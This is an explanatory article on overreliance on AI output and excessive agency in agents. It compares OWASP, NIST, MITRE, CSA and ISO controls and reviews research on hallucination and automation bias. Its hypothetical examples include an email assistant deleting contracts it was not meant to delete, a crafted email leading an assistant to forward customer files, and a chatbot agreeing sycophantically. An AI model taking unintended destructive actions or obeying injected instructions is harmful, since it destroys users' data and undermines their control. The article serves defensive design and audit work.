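# Overreliance on AI output and unintended actions by AI agents: causes and security controls

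## What overreliance and excessive agency mean

Overreliance and excessive agency are two ways an AI system's errors can lead to harm. Overreliance means accepting a model's output, or letting the model make a decision, when the output is wrong or the model is unsuited to the task. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, so that a bad output can do damage. Security organisations include both in their published lists of risks for developers who build software on AI models, and either can cause harm without an attacker.

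Two invented cases show the difference between overreliance and excessive agency. In the first, an analyst at an insurance firm asks a chatbot how much a competitor's premium income grew last year. The chatbot's answer is 14.2%. The true figure, 11.8%, is in the competitor's annual report, but the analyst has only an hour left and pastes 14.2% into a paper for the board without checking. In the second, a manager asks an email assistant to sort three thousand old messages into folders. The assistant can delete messages only because the component its developer installed included that function. It labels several hundred messages as duplicates and deletes them, including signed contracts.

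The chatbot could only produce text, so it could cause harm only if a person put that text into the board paper, whereas the email assistant could cause harm without anyone acting on its output.

### Why a model's text can be fluent and false

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In pretraining, developers fit it to a very large body of writing, usually by having it predict each word from the words before it. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers come from patterns it learned in training, and it doesn't look anything up unless a developer connects it to a search engine or a database.

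Models rarely get grammar and tone wrong because these follow patterns that recur across millions of sentences, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only if known. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Output like this, which is fluent and specific but invented, is usually called hallucination.

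The same paper gives a statistical reason to expect it. The proof relates writing to an easier task, which is marking statements as valid or invalid when half are true and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from pretraining generates errors at a rate at least twice its error rate on the marking task, minus two correction terms. One term is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each right date has 364 wrong ones. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, the marking can be little better than a coin toss,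 which pushes the lower bound on generated errors towards 100%. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. These results hold even when the training data contain no errors.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is that human raters, whose judgements guide much of post-training, prefer answers that agree with them. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs.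 The proof treats any mismatch between the model and the truth as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would presumably count as one. Kalai and colleagues do not count it, so under their definition a model that only ever said "I don't know" would be free of hallucination but useless.

The wording of an answer usually doesn't show when a model is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models that anyone can download on 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once with its main reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions. Across both versions, 75.3%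 of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40% of unhedged ones. The researchers had instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, so the share of wrong answers without a hedge could differ in an ordinary chat.

### How a tool call turns text into an action

A model on its own can write "I have deleted the duplicates", but it can't change the mailbox without a tool. A tool is a function that a model can call to read or change something, such as a database query or an email sender. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, usually over many steps.

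Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose the email assistant has tools for listing, moving and deleting messages. The developer's program sends the model the manager's request and a list of these tools, with each tool's name, description and inputs. To delete a message, the model produces a structured request that names the delete tool and identifies the message. The developer's program runs the code that deletes it, then sends the result back to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same cycle in five steps, using a weather lookup for Paris, where a mistaken call would do no damage.

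A tool request is model output, and the same process that produces a wrong birthday can also produce a wrong message identifier or a request to delete a message the user wanted filed. Ordinary code handles the request before anything is deleted, and it can refuse the request, hold it for a person to review, or record it. Many controls on agents work at this point. The developer does not always own that code. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, where one request from the developer's program can trigger several searches before the program receives a response.

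### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Overreliance is a behavior, so *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from trust, a state of mind that makes reliance more likely. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, an analyst with an hour left before a deadline may paste in a chatbot's figure despite thinking the chatbot rather unreliable.

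Security writers tend to define overreliance a little differently. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in its list for applications built on language models, defines overreliance as users placing excessive trust in generated content and failing to verify it. The two definitions differ when unchecked output happens to be correct. If the analyst's figure had been correct, the analyst would still have failed to verify it, but would not have accepted a wrong output. Researchers have good reason to prefer the definition based on wrong output, because they can plant wrong answers in an experiment and count how many people accept them.

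The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct model output. An analyst who once accepted a chatbot's mistake might ignore it when it correctly points out an arithmetic error in the next report. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". A warning that reduces overreliance may also make people reject more correct answers, so any remedy needs to consider both failures.

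Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It is one cause of overreliance, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. If the analyst remembered reading 11.8% somewhere and dropped that figure on seeing the chatbot's, the cause was automation bias. An analyst who had no idea of the figure and no time to look it up would have relied on the chatbot just as much, but mostly because of the deadline.

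### Excessive agency and unintended actions

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a large language model (LLM), "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause might be a hallucination or prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. OWASP traces the vulnerability itself to more functions, permissions or autonomy than the application needs.

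Excessive agency is therefore a condition of a system, and it can last for months without incident. The email assistant had it from the day its developer installed a component with a delete function. An unintended action is an event in which an agent does something its user or deployer did not mean it to do, whether or not its permissions allowed it. Either can occur without the other. An assistant that clears out spam needs to be able to delete email, and if it deletes a wedding invitation, the action is unintended even though the developer gave the assistant only what it needed for the job.

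Android Developers' guide for app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, describes the resulting actions as "unintended, unauthorized, and potentially harmful". An action can be unintended without being unauthorised. Nobody intended the assistant to delete the contracts, but the mail server treated the deletions as authorised because the assistant logged in with valid credentials and used a function it had. A permission check tests only authorisation, so it would have allowed every deletion.

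### Users, engineers, and where the two failures meet

The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide to AI security, distinguishes the two failures by who trusts the model too much (*General controls*, part 1.3). In overreliance it is the users, and in excessive agency it is the engineers, who give the model "excessive functionality, permissions, or autonomy". This distinction helps identify whose behaviour has to change. The analyst needs a reason to check the figure and a quick way to do it. The assistant's developer needs to remove the delete function, however careful the manager is.

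"User" and "engineer" are best read as roles. An office worker who connects an assistant to a mailbox and grants it every permission is acting as an engineer, probably without knowing it. According to the same page, users and administrators have an incentive to leave permissions broad, because working out what a task needs takes time and a wrong guess can make the task fail. The page also describes excessive agency as a possible result of overreliance. That seems right, because engineers are users too, and after watching a model answer well for weeks they may give it more agency than they should.

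Overreliance and excessive agency occur together when an agent acts on its own wrong output. The email assistant first falsely stated that several hundred messages were duplicates. In a chat window, the manager could have read that statement and doubted it. Here, it became part of the input for the assistant's next step and led to the delete requests. The definition in *Artificial intelligence overreliance*, by the Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre, allows for this because it includes "people or systems" that may treat output as correct without appropriate checks.

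OWASP's 2026 list has moved the same way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, its misinformation entry now covers output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action, as well as a human decision. The security company Invicti quotes the new edition's phrase for this, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant hallucinates a security flaw and files a critical ticket, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. If the assistant had permission to change live systems, the same error could do far more damage.

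### Preventing, detecting and limiting harm

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm. A control catalogue is a published list of risks and controls. Organisations choose controls from it, and auditors can check organisations against it.

For the email assistant, a preventive control would be a mailbox connection that can read and move messages but not delete them. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task requires. A detective control would be an alert when the assistant deletes more than a handful of messages in a minute. A cap on deletions per hour or a recycle bin that keeps deleted messages for thirty days would limit the harm. In the analyst's case, the firm could apply equivalent controls by supplying growth figures from a database, having a colleague check each number against its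 source, or circulating the paper as a draft so that a correction can reach the board before it votes.

These labels depend on which harm is meant. A mailbox connection without a delete function prevents deletions, but the model will still misclassify contracts as duplicates and may file them in the wrong folder. This is why OWASP can call least privilege preventive and also list it among the controls that limit the effects of unwanted behaviour. Human approval, which blocks an action until a person allows it, is harder to classify. The AI Exchange treats it as part of oversight, which it describes as mainly about detection, while OWASP's entry on excessive agency lists it as a preventive measure. That entry lists activity logs and rate limits separately, as measures that will not prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage. The distinction matters in practice because a log first read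 on Monday cannot stop contracts from being deleted on Friday.

### Why security catalogues cover failures without an attacker

OWASP's AI Exchange names several causes of unwanted model behaviour that involve no attack, including poor training data, engineering mistakes and outdated models. It calls the control of this behaviour a shared responsibility that goes beyond security, a field that developed around adversaries.

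One reason to include such failures is the harm they cause. Security teams protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a deleted contract is unavailable whether a criminal or a misclassification caused the deletion. OWASP's misinformation entry describes a hypothetical company that offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit, even though no attacker was involved.

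The controls for attacks and honest errors are also largely the same. A crafted email could have induced the assistant to delete the contracts, and a mailbox connection that cannot delete would have stopped both that attack and the honest error. An engineer can therefore choose permissions without knowing which will happen first. When OWASP (2026) announced its new list, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, described the approach as "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what such systems can access, decide and do. The argument is weaker for overreliance, because no permission setting stops an analyst from copying a number. Controls on overreliance have to address what people notice and how much time they have to check.

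## The catalogues and what they say about the two failures

An insurance firm that wanted rules to prevent both accidents, the wrong figure in the board paper and the deleted contracts, could consult at least eight published documents. Three come from OWASP, and the others come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the non-profit organisations MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Nearly all of them address excessive agency in specific terms. They cover overreliance in less depth, and they differ on whether the problem lies with the user, the model or the system around both.

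### What each kind of document obliges anyone to do

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of the risks OWASP considers most serious. Each entry includes suggested measures, but teams mainly use the list to decide what to look at first. Following it is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract. The insurance firm, for example, could require the assistant's developer to show how the product deals with all ten entries.

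Each measure in a control catalogue usually has a number and wording that an auditor can compare with evidence. The best-known general catalogue is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which covers topics ranging from passwords to fire protection. US federal agencies must choose their security controls from it. Private firms don't have to, although customers may expect it of firms that sell to the government.

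An overlay adapts an existing catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the controls that matter for that system and adding guidance on how to apply them. An overlay for email assistants might add to the general control on least privilege that the assistant's own login needs a review and that permission to delete needs a separate justification. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can then keep its existing audits. An agency has to follow the overlay only if the agency, or whoever oversees it, adopts it.

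ISO/IEC 42001 is the management standard for AI. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI work, assess risks, choose controls and check them later. Adoption is voluntary, and a firm that adopts the standard can pay an outside body to audit its compliance and issue a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the firm has a working process for managing AI, but not that a particular assistant is unable to delete contracts.

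None of these documents is a law, and existing laws can miss both failures. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) compares OWASP's list with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Manufacturers must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the Act governs products, not the way a customer deploys an agent. The manufacturer would have to report a flaw in the assistant's mailbox component if attackers were exploiting it, but this duty would not apply if the insurance firm had simply given a sound component too much access.

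### The two entries since 2023

OWASP published its first list of risks for language model applications in 2023, with Excessive Agency eighth and Overreliance ninth. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University (LMU) describe Excessive Agency as granting models "too much autonomy or privilege to take actions" and Overreliance as trusting model output without verifying it. The seventh entry, Insecure Plugin Design, covered add-ons that lacked proper authentication or input checks.

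The 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, had no separate entry for plugins, and Excessive Agency rose to sixth. Most of that entry's examples concern what an extension can access. In one, an extension only needs to read a database but logs in with an identity that can also change and delete records. In another, an extension meant to open one user's documents connects through an account with access to everyone's. A third extension deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation, which OWASP classes as excessive autonomy.

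The 2025 edition replaced the Overreliance heading with Misinformation, in ninth place, and OWASP described overreliance within that entry as "a related issue". The change moved the subject of the entry from a person's behaviour to a model's output. The insurance firm's problem would be classed as an analyst not checking a number under the 2023 heading, and as a chatbot producing 14.2% under the 2025 one. A developer who reads the newer heading is more likely to start by improving the answers, for instance by connecting the chatbot to company reports, and may address the analyst's deadline much later or not at all.

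In the 2026 edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), Excessive Agency is third and Misinformation seventh. The Misinformation entry has changed its emphasis again. OWASP now treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system rather than carelessness by users, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's commentary on a Taiwanese IT forum. Eric points out that this risk requires no permissions or tool call. If a program that summarises documents invents a passage, the harm is done once a person believes it or another process acts on it.

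The Excessive Agency entry changed much less. In *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 observes that the entry rose in the ranking without gaining notable new content, and concludes that a danger people had already described had begun to occur in practice. That fits the account of Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs. He says that when the list began, most applications were chat windows or single-step tools, whereas by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permissions had become the norm.

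OWASP renumbers the entries in each edition, so a contract or audit that cites one needs to give the year. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption (runaway use of computing resources) in 2026. LLM09 has been Overreliance, then Misinformation, and is now Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concerns the databases that models search for relevant text. Eric found that the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, more than a week after the 2026 edition appeared elsewhere on the site.

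### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions of its list on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also used records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs, which interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that the project gathered 7,714 records and built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to read them. The classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort, and the remaining 14% or so were left out.

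The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident records for one quarter. The project's leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that a single noisy year of records could wrongly override the voters' judgement. They considered a quarter of the weight enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the records differed widely, but too little for imperfect data to change the whole list.

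The vote still strongly affected the ranking. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incident records alone, but practitioners voted it first and it stayed first in the published list.

A weighted average of positions could hardly have given that result. Suppose prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh in the records. Its average would be 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports that the vote and the records fully agreed on it. If both put it second, its average would be 2, which would have placed it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than positions, or made a further adjustment. It may have combined scores, so that a large win in the vote counted for more than a narrow one. To take invented scores, if prompt injection scored 1.0 in the vote and 0 in the records,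 its total would be 0.75, while an entry that scored 0.6 in both would total only 0.6. The order therefore depends on what OWASP weighted as well as on the "75/25" split.

The gap was reversed for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records. Invicti describes this gap as the widest on the list. Misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh because the vote carried three times as much weight as the records.

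Both practitioners' votes and the incident record supported excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, calls it the risk on which "expert judgment and the record agree most clearly". Invicti makes the same claim, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that sensitive information disclosure is the only entry on which the two fully agree. The agreement makes third place better supported than most positions on the list, but the two measures aren't fully independent, because practitioners read about incidents. A well-publicised case of an agent wiping a database could add both a record and some votes. Commercial interest is a smaller worry. Zenity sells security for agents, and Constantin advises readers to remember that Wilson is both a leader of the project and an executive at Exabeam, a security company.

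Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that a system that repairs its own security flaws needs considerable agency, so cutting that agency would make it less useful and easier to attack. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", he said, provided it is directed at the right thing. His argument counts against cutting permissions across the board, but it is weaker against OWASP's entry, which defines excess by what an application needs. Under that definition, permission to change code isn't excessive for an agent whose job is to repair it. The ranking can't settle the harder question of who decides how much agency the job needs.

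### What the incident records can show

OWASP says public databases record few successful prompt injection attacks because security teams work hard to prevent them. The count therefore "understates the risk", according to an OWASP passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The low count doesn't show that teams could safely relax these defenses.

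That is plausible, but the records can't confirm it. The count would also be low if few people attempted such attacks, or if most attacks succeeded without anyone noticing. If defences explain the low count, they should also have lowered the count for sensitive information disclosure, because companies were working to stop data leaks long before language models existed. Yet that risk ranked high in both the vote and the records. Logs of blocked attacks would be better evidence, as would a comparison between companies with strong defences and companies with none.

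The way records are classified is another possible explanation. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds risks that amplify the damage, and the centre holds the final impacts. Excessive agency is mainly an amplifier. Suppose a crafted email makes the insurance firm's assistant forward customer files to a stranger. Prompt injection let the attacker in, excessive agency let the assistant send the files, and sensitive information was disclosed. If a classifier gives each record a single label, it counts only one of these three risks. A press report is likely to mention the leaked files but may never explain how the attacker got in, so the classifier would tend not to choose prompt injection.

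A vulnerability database typically receives an entry when someone finds and reports a flaw in a product, and the flaw gets a public identifier. This may happen long before the flaw harms anyone. The entry concerns a product that many customers share, so the insurance firm's decision to give one assistant too much access to one mailbox would normally get no identifier, even after the contracts had gone.

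Databases of AI harms rely heavily on news coverage and other public documents. A lawyer who cites invented cases is likely to appear in one, because the judge writes about it and reporters read the judgment. The analyst's 14.2% would probably appear in neither kind of database, because if a director noticed the error, the firm would correct the paper and say nothing in public. The databases therefore over-represent wrong answers that embarrass someone in public and miss many that never become public. Misinformation could be ranked too high or too low as a result, and the count alone can't show which.

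What counts as an incident matters as much as how it gets reported. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset that sorts its entries by OWASP's 2025 list, includes real breaches and misuse, but also published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers and findings from security tests. It has one entry for each probe in garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses. Each of these entries records a kind of attack, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The dataset excludes harms that involve only bias or unfairness. According to an announcement, it has 7,725 entries, each marked as curated, reviewed or automatic so that users can filter by how carefully someone has checked it. OWASP may have applied stricter rules to its own records, but this dataset shows that a catalogue can list many more incidents than events in which somebody lost something.

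Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how often each failure happens per use or attempt. If wrong answers caused 600 recorded incidents and prompt injection caused 60, the reason could be that people ask chatbots for facts billions of times a day and attackers try injection far less often. Unless someone weights the records by severity, a false security alert that wastes three hours of an engineer's time also counts the same as a wrong diagnosis that harms patients.

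Advait Patel, an engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, whereas the records measure what has caused harm. The voters work in security, so they see attacks. When an analyst copies a wrong figure or a customer service bot invents a refund policy, the complaint usually goes to a line manager or the legal department. Invicti attributes the gap between the vote and the records to teams still judging misinformation by how people used models in the past, when a wrong answer stayed in a chat window. The gap is a good reason for a security team to ask other departments what harm wrong answers have caused, but it is weak evidence for where misinformation belongs on the list.

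A risk can also fall in rank without becoming any less dangerous. Improper Output Handling, which covers software that passes a model's output to other programs without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened its scope. Patel attributes the fall to more urgent risks ranked above it.

### OWASP's list for agents and the AI Exchange

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The 2026 edition of the older list draws a boundary between the two for the first time, according to Invicti. The older list covers models that work as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. The email assistant falls under both because it is part of a mail application and deletes messages on its own. OWASP acknowledges that neither list is complete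 without the other, and the Excessive Agency entry refers readers to the agentic list.

The agentic list has no entry called Excessive Agency and covers the subject in several other entries. Tool Misuse and Exploitation deals with agents that use a legitimate tool in a harmful way, which can happen because of an attack or an ambiguous instruction. The deleted contracts would fit there. Identity and Privilege Abuse deals with agents that inherit or keep access they shouldn't have. The entry on human-agent trust is the closest to overreliance, though it is largely about people who exploit that trust. Cascading Failures covers a related problem, in which one agent's error, possibly a hallucination, spreads to other agents that accept it.

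OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a continually updated 384-page guide. Following it is voluntary, but it may affect organisations that have never heard of it, because its material is used in formal standards. OWASP says the guide shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act.

Its section on general controls lists seven controls on unwanted model behaviour. Least model privilege, which limits what a model can do and access, addresses excessive agency most directly. Oversight, by people or by automated rules, can help with either failure. Transparency (telling users how a system works and how far they can trust it) and explainability (showing why it gave a particular answer) are relevant to overreliance. The remaining three are model alignment, which trains or instructs the model to behave as intended, continuous validation, which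 keeps testing it after release, and testing for unwanted bias. These three aim to make the model wrong less often, but they don't change what happens when a person or a program accepts a wrong answer.

The Exchange covers the two failures more evenly than the ranked lists do. A developer who works through all seven controls has to consider both what the assistant can delete and what its users know about its accuracy. The Exchange leaves harder questions open, such as whether an accuracy notice changes what a hurried analyst does.

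### NIST's profile for generative AI and its control overlays

NIST published *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) in July 2024 as a companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The profile describes twelve risks, without ranking them, and suggests actions for each.

NIST's profile places overreliance under a risk it calls "human-AI configuration", meaning the way an organisation arranges work between people and an AI system. The same risk includes automation bias, emotional attachment to a system, the habit of treating it as human, and algorithmic aversion, in which people avoid a system's output even when it would help them. The profile is one of the few documents here that also covers underreliance, since the security lists mostly cover too much trust.

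NIST lists hallucination, which it calls confabulation, as a separate risk from human-AI configuration. This helps the insurance firm because the two risks call for different work. For confabulation, the firm would test how often the chatbot invents growth figures. For human-AI configuration, it would decide which tasks analysts may give the chatbot and monitor what happens when they use it. The firm would need to do this even if the chatbot tested well. If the chatbot were right 98% of the time, analysts would have good reason to stop checking its answers, and the wrong 2% would go straight into board papers.

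The profile is much weaker on excessive agency. NIST wrote it when most people used generative AI through a chat window, and none of its twelve risks concerns what a model may do with tools. Some of its suggested actions on information security and connected components help, but a developer would find no heading that covers the assistant's delete function.

SP 800-53 has covered that problem for years without mentioning language models. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". An assistant that sorts a manager's mail is such a process, so an auditor could already ask why it has permission to delete messages. But AC-6 is worded generally and doesn't explain how to judge what permissions an agent needs when it picks its own steps, or whether a manager's approval of one deletion covers the next three hundred.

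NIST began a project in August 2025 to fill gaps like these with overlays for AI systems, and renamed it COSIS in October 2026. The original plan had five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents working together, and developers of AI systems. An organisation that wants to use the agent overlays in an audit should check which ones NIST has issued and whether they are drafts or final. Even final overlays would probably do more about excessive agency than overreliance, because SP 800-53 is a catalogue for protecting systems and information. Its controls on access and logging transfer easily to an agent, but it has no obvious control for an analyst who believes a wrong number from an AI system.

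### MITRE ATLAS, the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with real cases and mitigations. It doesn't rank the methods, and compliance is voluntary. Its mitigations for agents include restricting their permissions and tools, and having a person confirm actions. These would also have protected the contracts from an accidental error, but a team that starts from ATLAS thinks first about what an attacker would do, and may never consider that an assistant could misread a folder.

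ATLAS covers overreliance mainly as something attackers can exploit. For example, a coding assistant may recommend a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns of this can publish a harmful package under that name and wait for developers to install it. ATLAS describes both the search for invented package names and the publication of the fake package. It offers much less help with fabrications that involve no attacker, such as an invented growth figure.

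The Cloud Security Alliance released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix extends the alliance's older catalogue for cloud services and has 243 control objectives in 18 areas. It is voluntary, but suppliers can use it to answer customers' security questionnaires, so a large customer can in effect require it.

The matrix also assigns controls to companies in the supply chain, such as the model provider, the application developer and the customer. This helps with excessive agency because it is often unclear which company is responsible for permissions. With the email assistant, the maker of the mailbox component included the delete function, the developer installed the component, and the insurance firm connected it to a real mailbox. Each could reasonably have assumed that another had checked the permissions. For overreliance, the matrix offers mostly indirect help, through controls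 on governance and human supervision.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the only one of the eight documents written as a management standard. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation that seeks certification must record which it applies and justify any it leaves out. Under several controls relevant to overreliance, the organisation should give users the information they need about a system, set out how to use it responsibly, and make sure people use it for its intended purpose. If the insurance firm had decided that its chatbot was for drafting text and not for looking up figures, an auditor could ask how the firm had told the analysts and whether they followed the rule.

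On excessive agency, the standard requires the organisation to assess risks and includes controls on monitoring and event logs, but it doesn't specify which tools a developer should remove. Two certified firms could make opposite decisions about whether to remove the same delete function, provided each had documented its reasons.

The catalogues increasingly refer to one another. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine outside frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes NIST AI 600-1, ATLAS, the AI Controls Matrix and the agentic list, but not SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 42001. These links help an auditor find related text but give little indication of how strong it is. For example, a link from Misinformation may lead to a specific control or to a general sentence about oversight.

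### Coverage of the two failures

The table compares the eight documents. "Direct" means a document names the failure or deals with its main causes, and "indirect" means controls written for other purposes would help.

| Catalogue | Kind and status | Overreliance | Excessive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ranked risk list, voluntary; current edition August 2026 | Direct, within Misinformation (seventh) | Direct, with its own entry (third) |
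| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ranked risk list, voluntary; December 2025 | Partly direct, mainly where someone exploits trust | Direct, across several entries on tools and privileges |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Guide and control catalogue, voluntary; OWASP updates it continually | Direct, through transparency, explainability and oversight | Direct, through least model privilege and oversight |
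| NIST AI 600-1 | Risk profile with suggested actions, voluntary; July 2024 | Direct, under human-AI configuration; also covers underreliance | Indirect, through information security and connected components |
| NIST SP 800-53 and the COSIS overlays | Control catalogue, compulsory for US federal agencies; overlay project began in 2025 | Little in the general catalogue | Direct on privileges in the general catalogue; two of the five planned overlays concern agents |
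| MITRE ATLAS | Knowledge base of attacks and mitigations, voluntary | Indirect, where attackers exploit invented output | Direct, but from the viewpoint of an attack |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Control catalogue, voluntary unless a contract requires it; July 2025 | Indirect, through governance and supervision | Direct on access, with responsibilities for each company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard, voluntary, with certification; December 2023 | Partly direct, through user information and intended use | Indirect, through risk assessment, monitoring and logs |

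## Why people accept wrong output, and how that is measured

The insurance analyst read the chatbot's fluent answer, judged how reliable it was, and weighed the effort of opening the competitor's annual report, probably within a few seconds. The analyst then accepted the 14.2% figure, rather than editing or rejecting it, and pasted it into the board paper. Each of these steps can go wrong for different reasons, so a firm that wants fewer wrong figures in its board papers needs to know which steps fail and how often.

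### From a fluent answer to an accepted one

Readers usually can't see how a model arrived at an answer, so they have to judge the answer by its tone, detail, layout and references. These cues work fairly well with people, because a colleague who only half remembers a growth figure will usually hesitate or say so. A model's tone is much less informative, since most of the wrong answers Sadi and colleagues collected contained no hedge. Ibrahim and colleagues report that readers take a plain statement as a confident one, and that the human raters who guide post-training often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right.

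Researchers know less about the effect of tone alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

Agreement is another weak cue, because models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the analyst vaguely remembered 14% and asked the chatbot whether growth had been "about 14%". A yes would feel like a second source, even if the model agreed only because the question contained the number.

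Past accuracy is a better cue, since a tool that has been right many times is probably right now, but relying on it can lead people to stop looking for the occasional error. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to them.

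People may also remember a tool as more accurate than it was, because they count errors they never noticed as successes. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* covers 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made their diagnoses more accurate.

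Even readers who doubt AI output have to decide whether checking it is worth the effort. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 software developers, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. 99.1% of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Developers who read more carefully reported this less often, with a correlation of −0.53. These are self-reports, and developers who never read the code closely may miss some of the bugs, in which case the true relationship would be stronger.

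The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases overreliance by leaving people less time to check AI output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, some of them under time pressure. In 38 cases, or about 7%, an expert's initial estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, but the expert followed the AI's advice to the wrong side. These errors were about as frequent with time pressure as without it, but under pressure the experts' estimates ended up further from the truth. The study had too little data for formal tests, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on how often the errors occurred.

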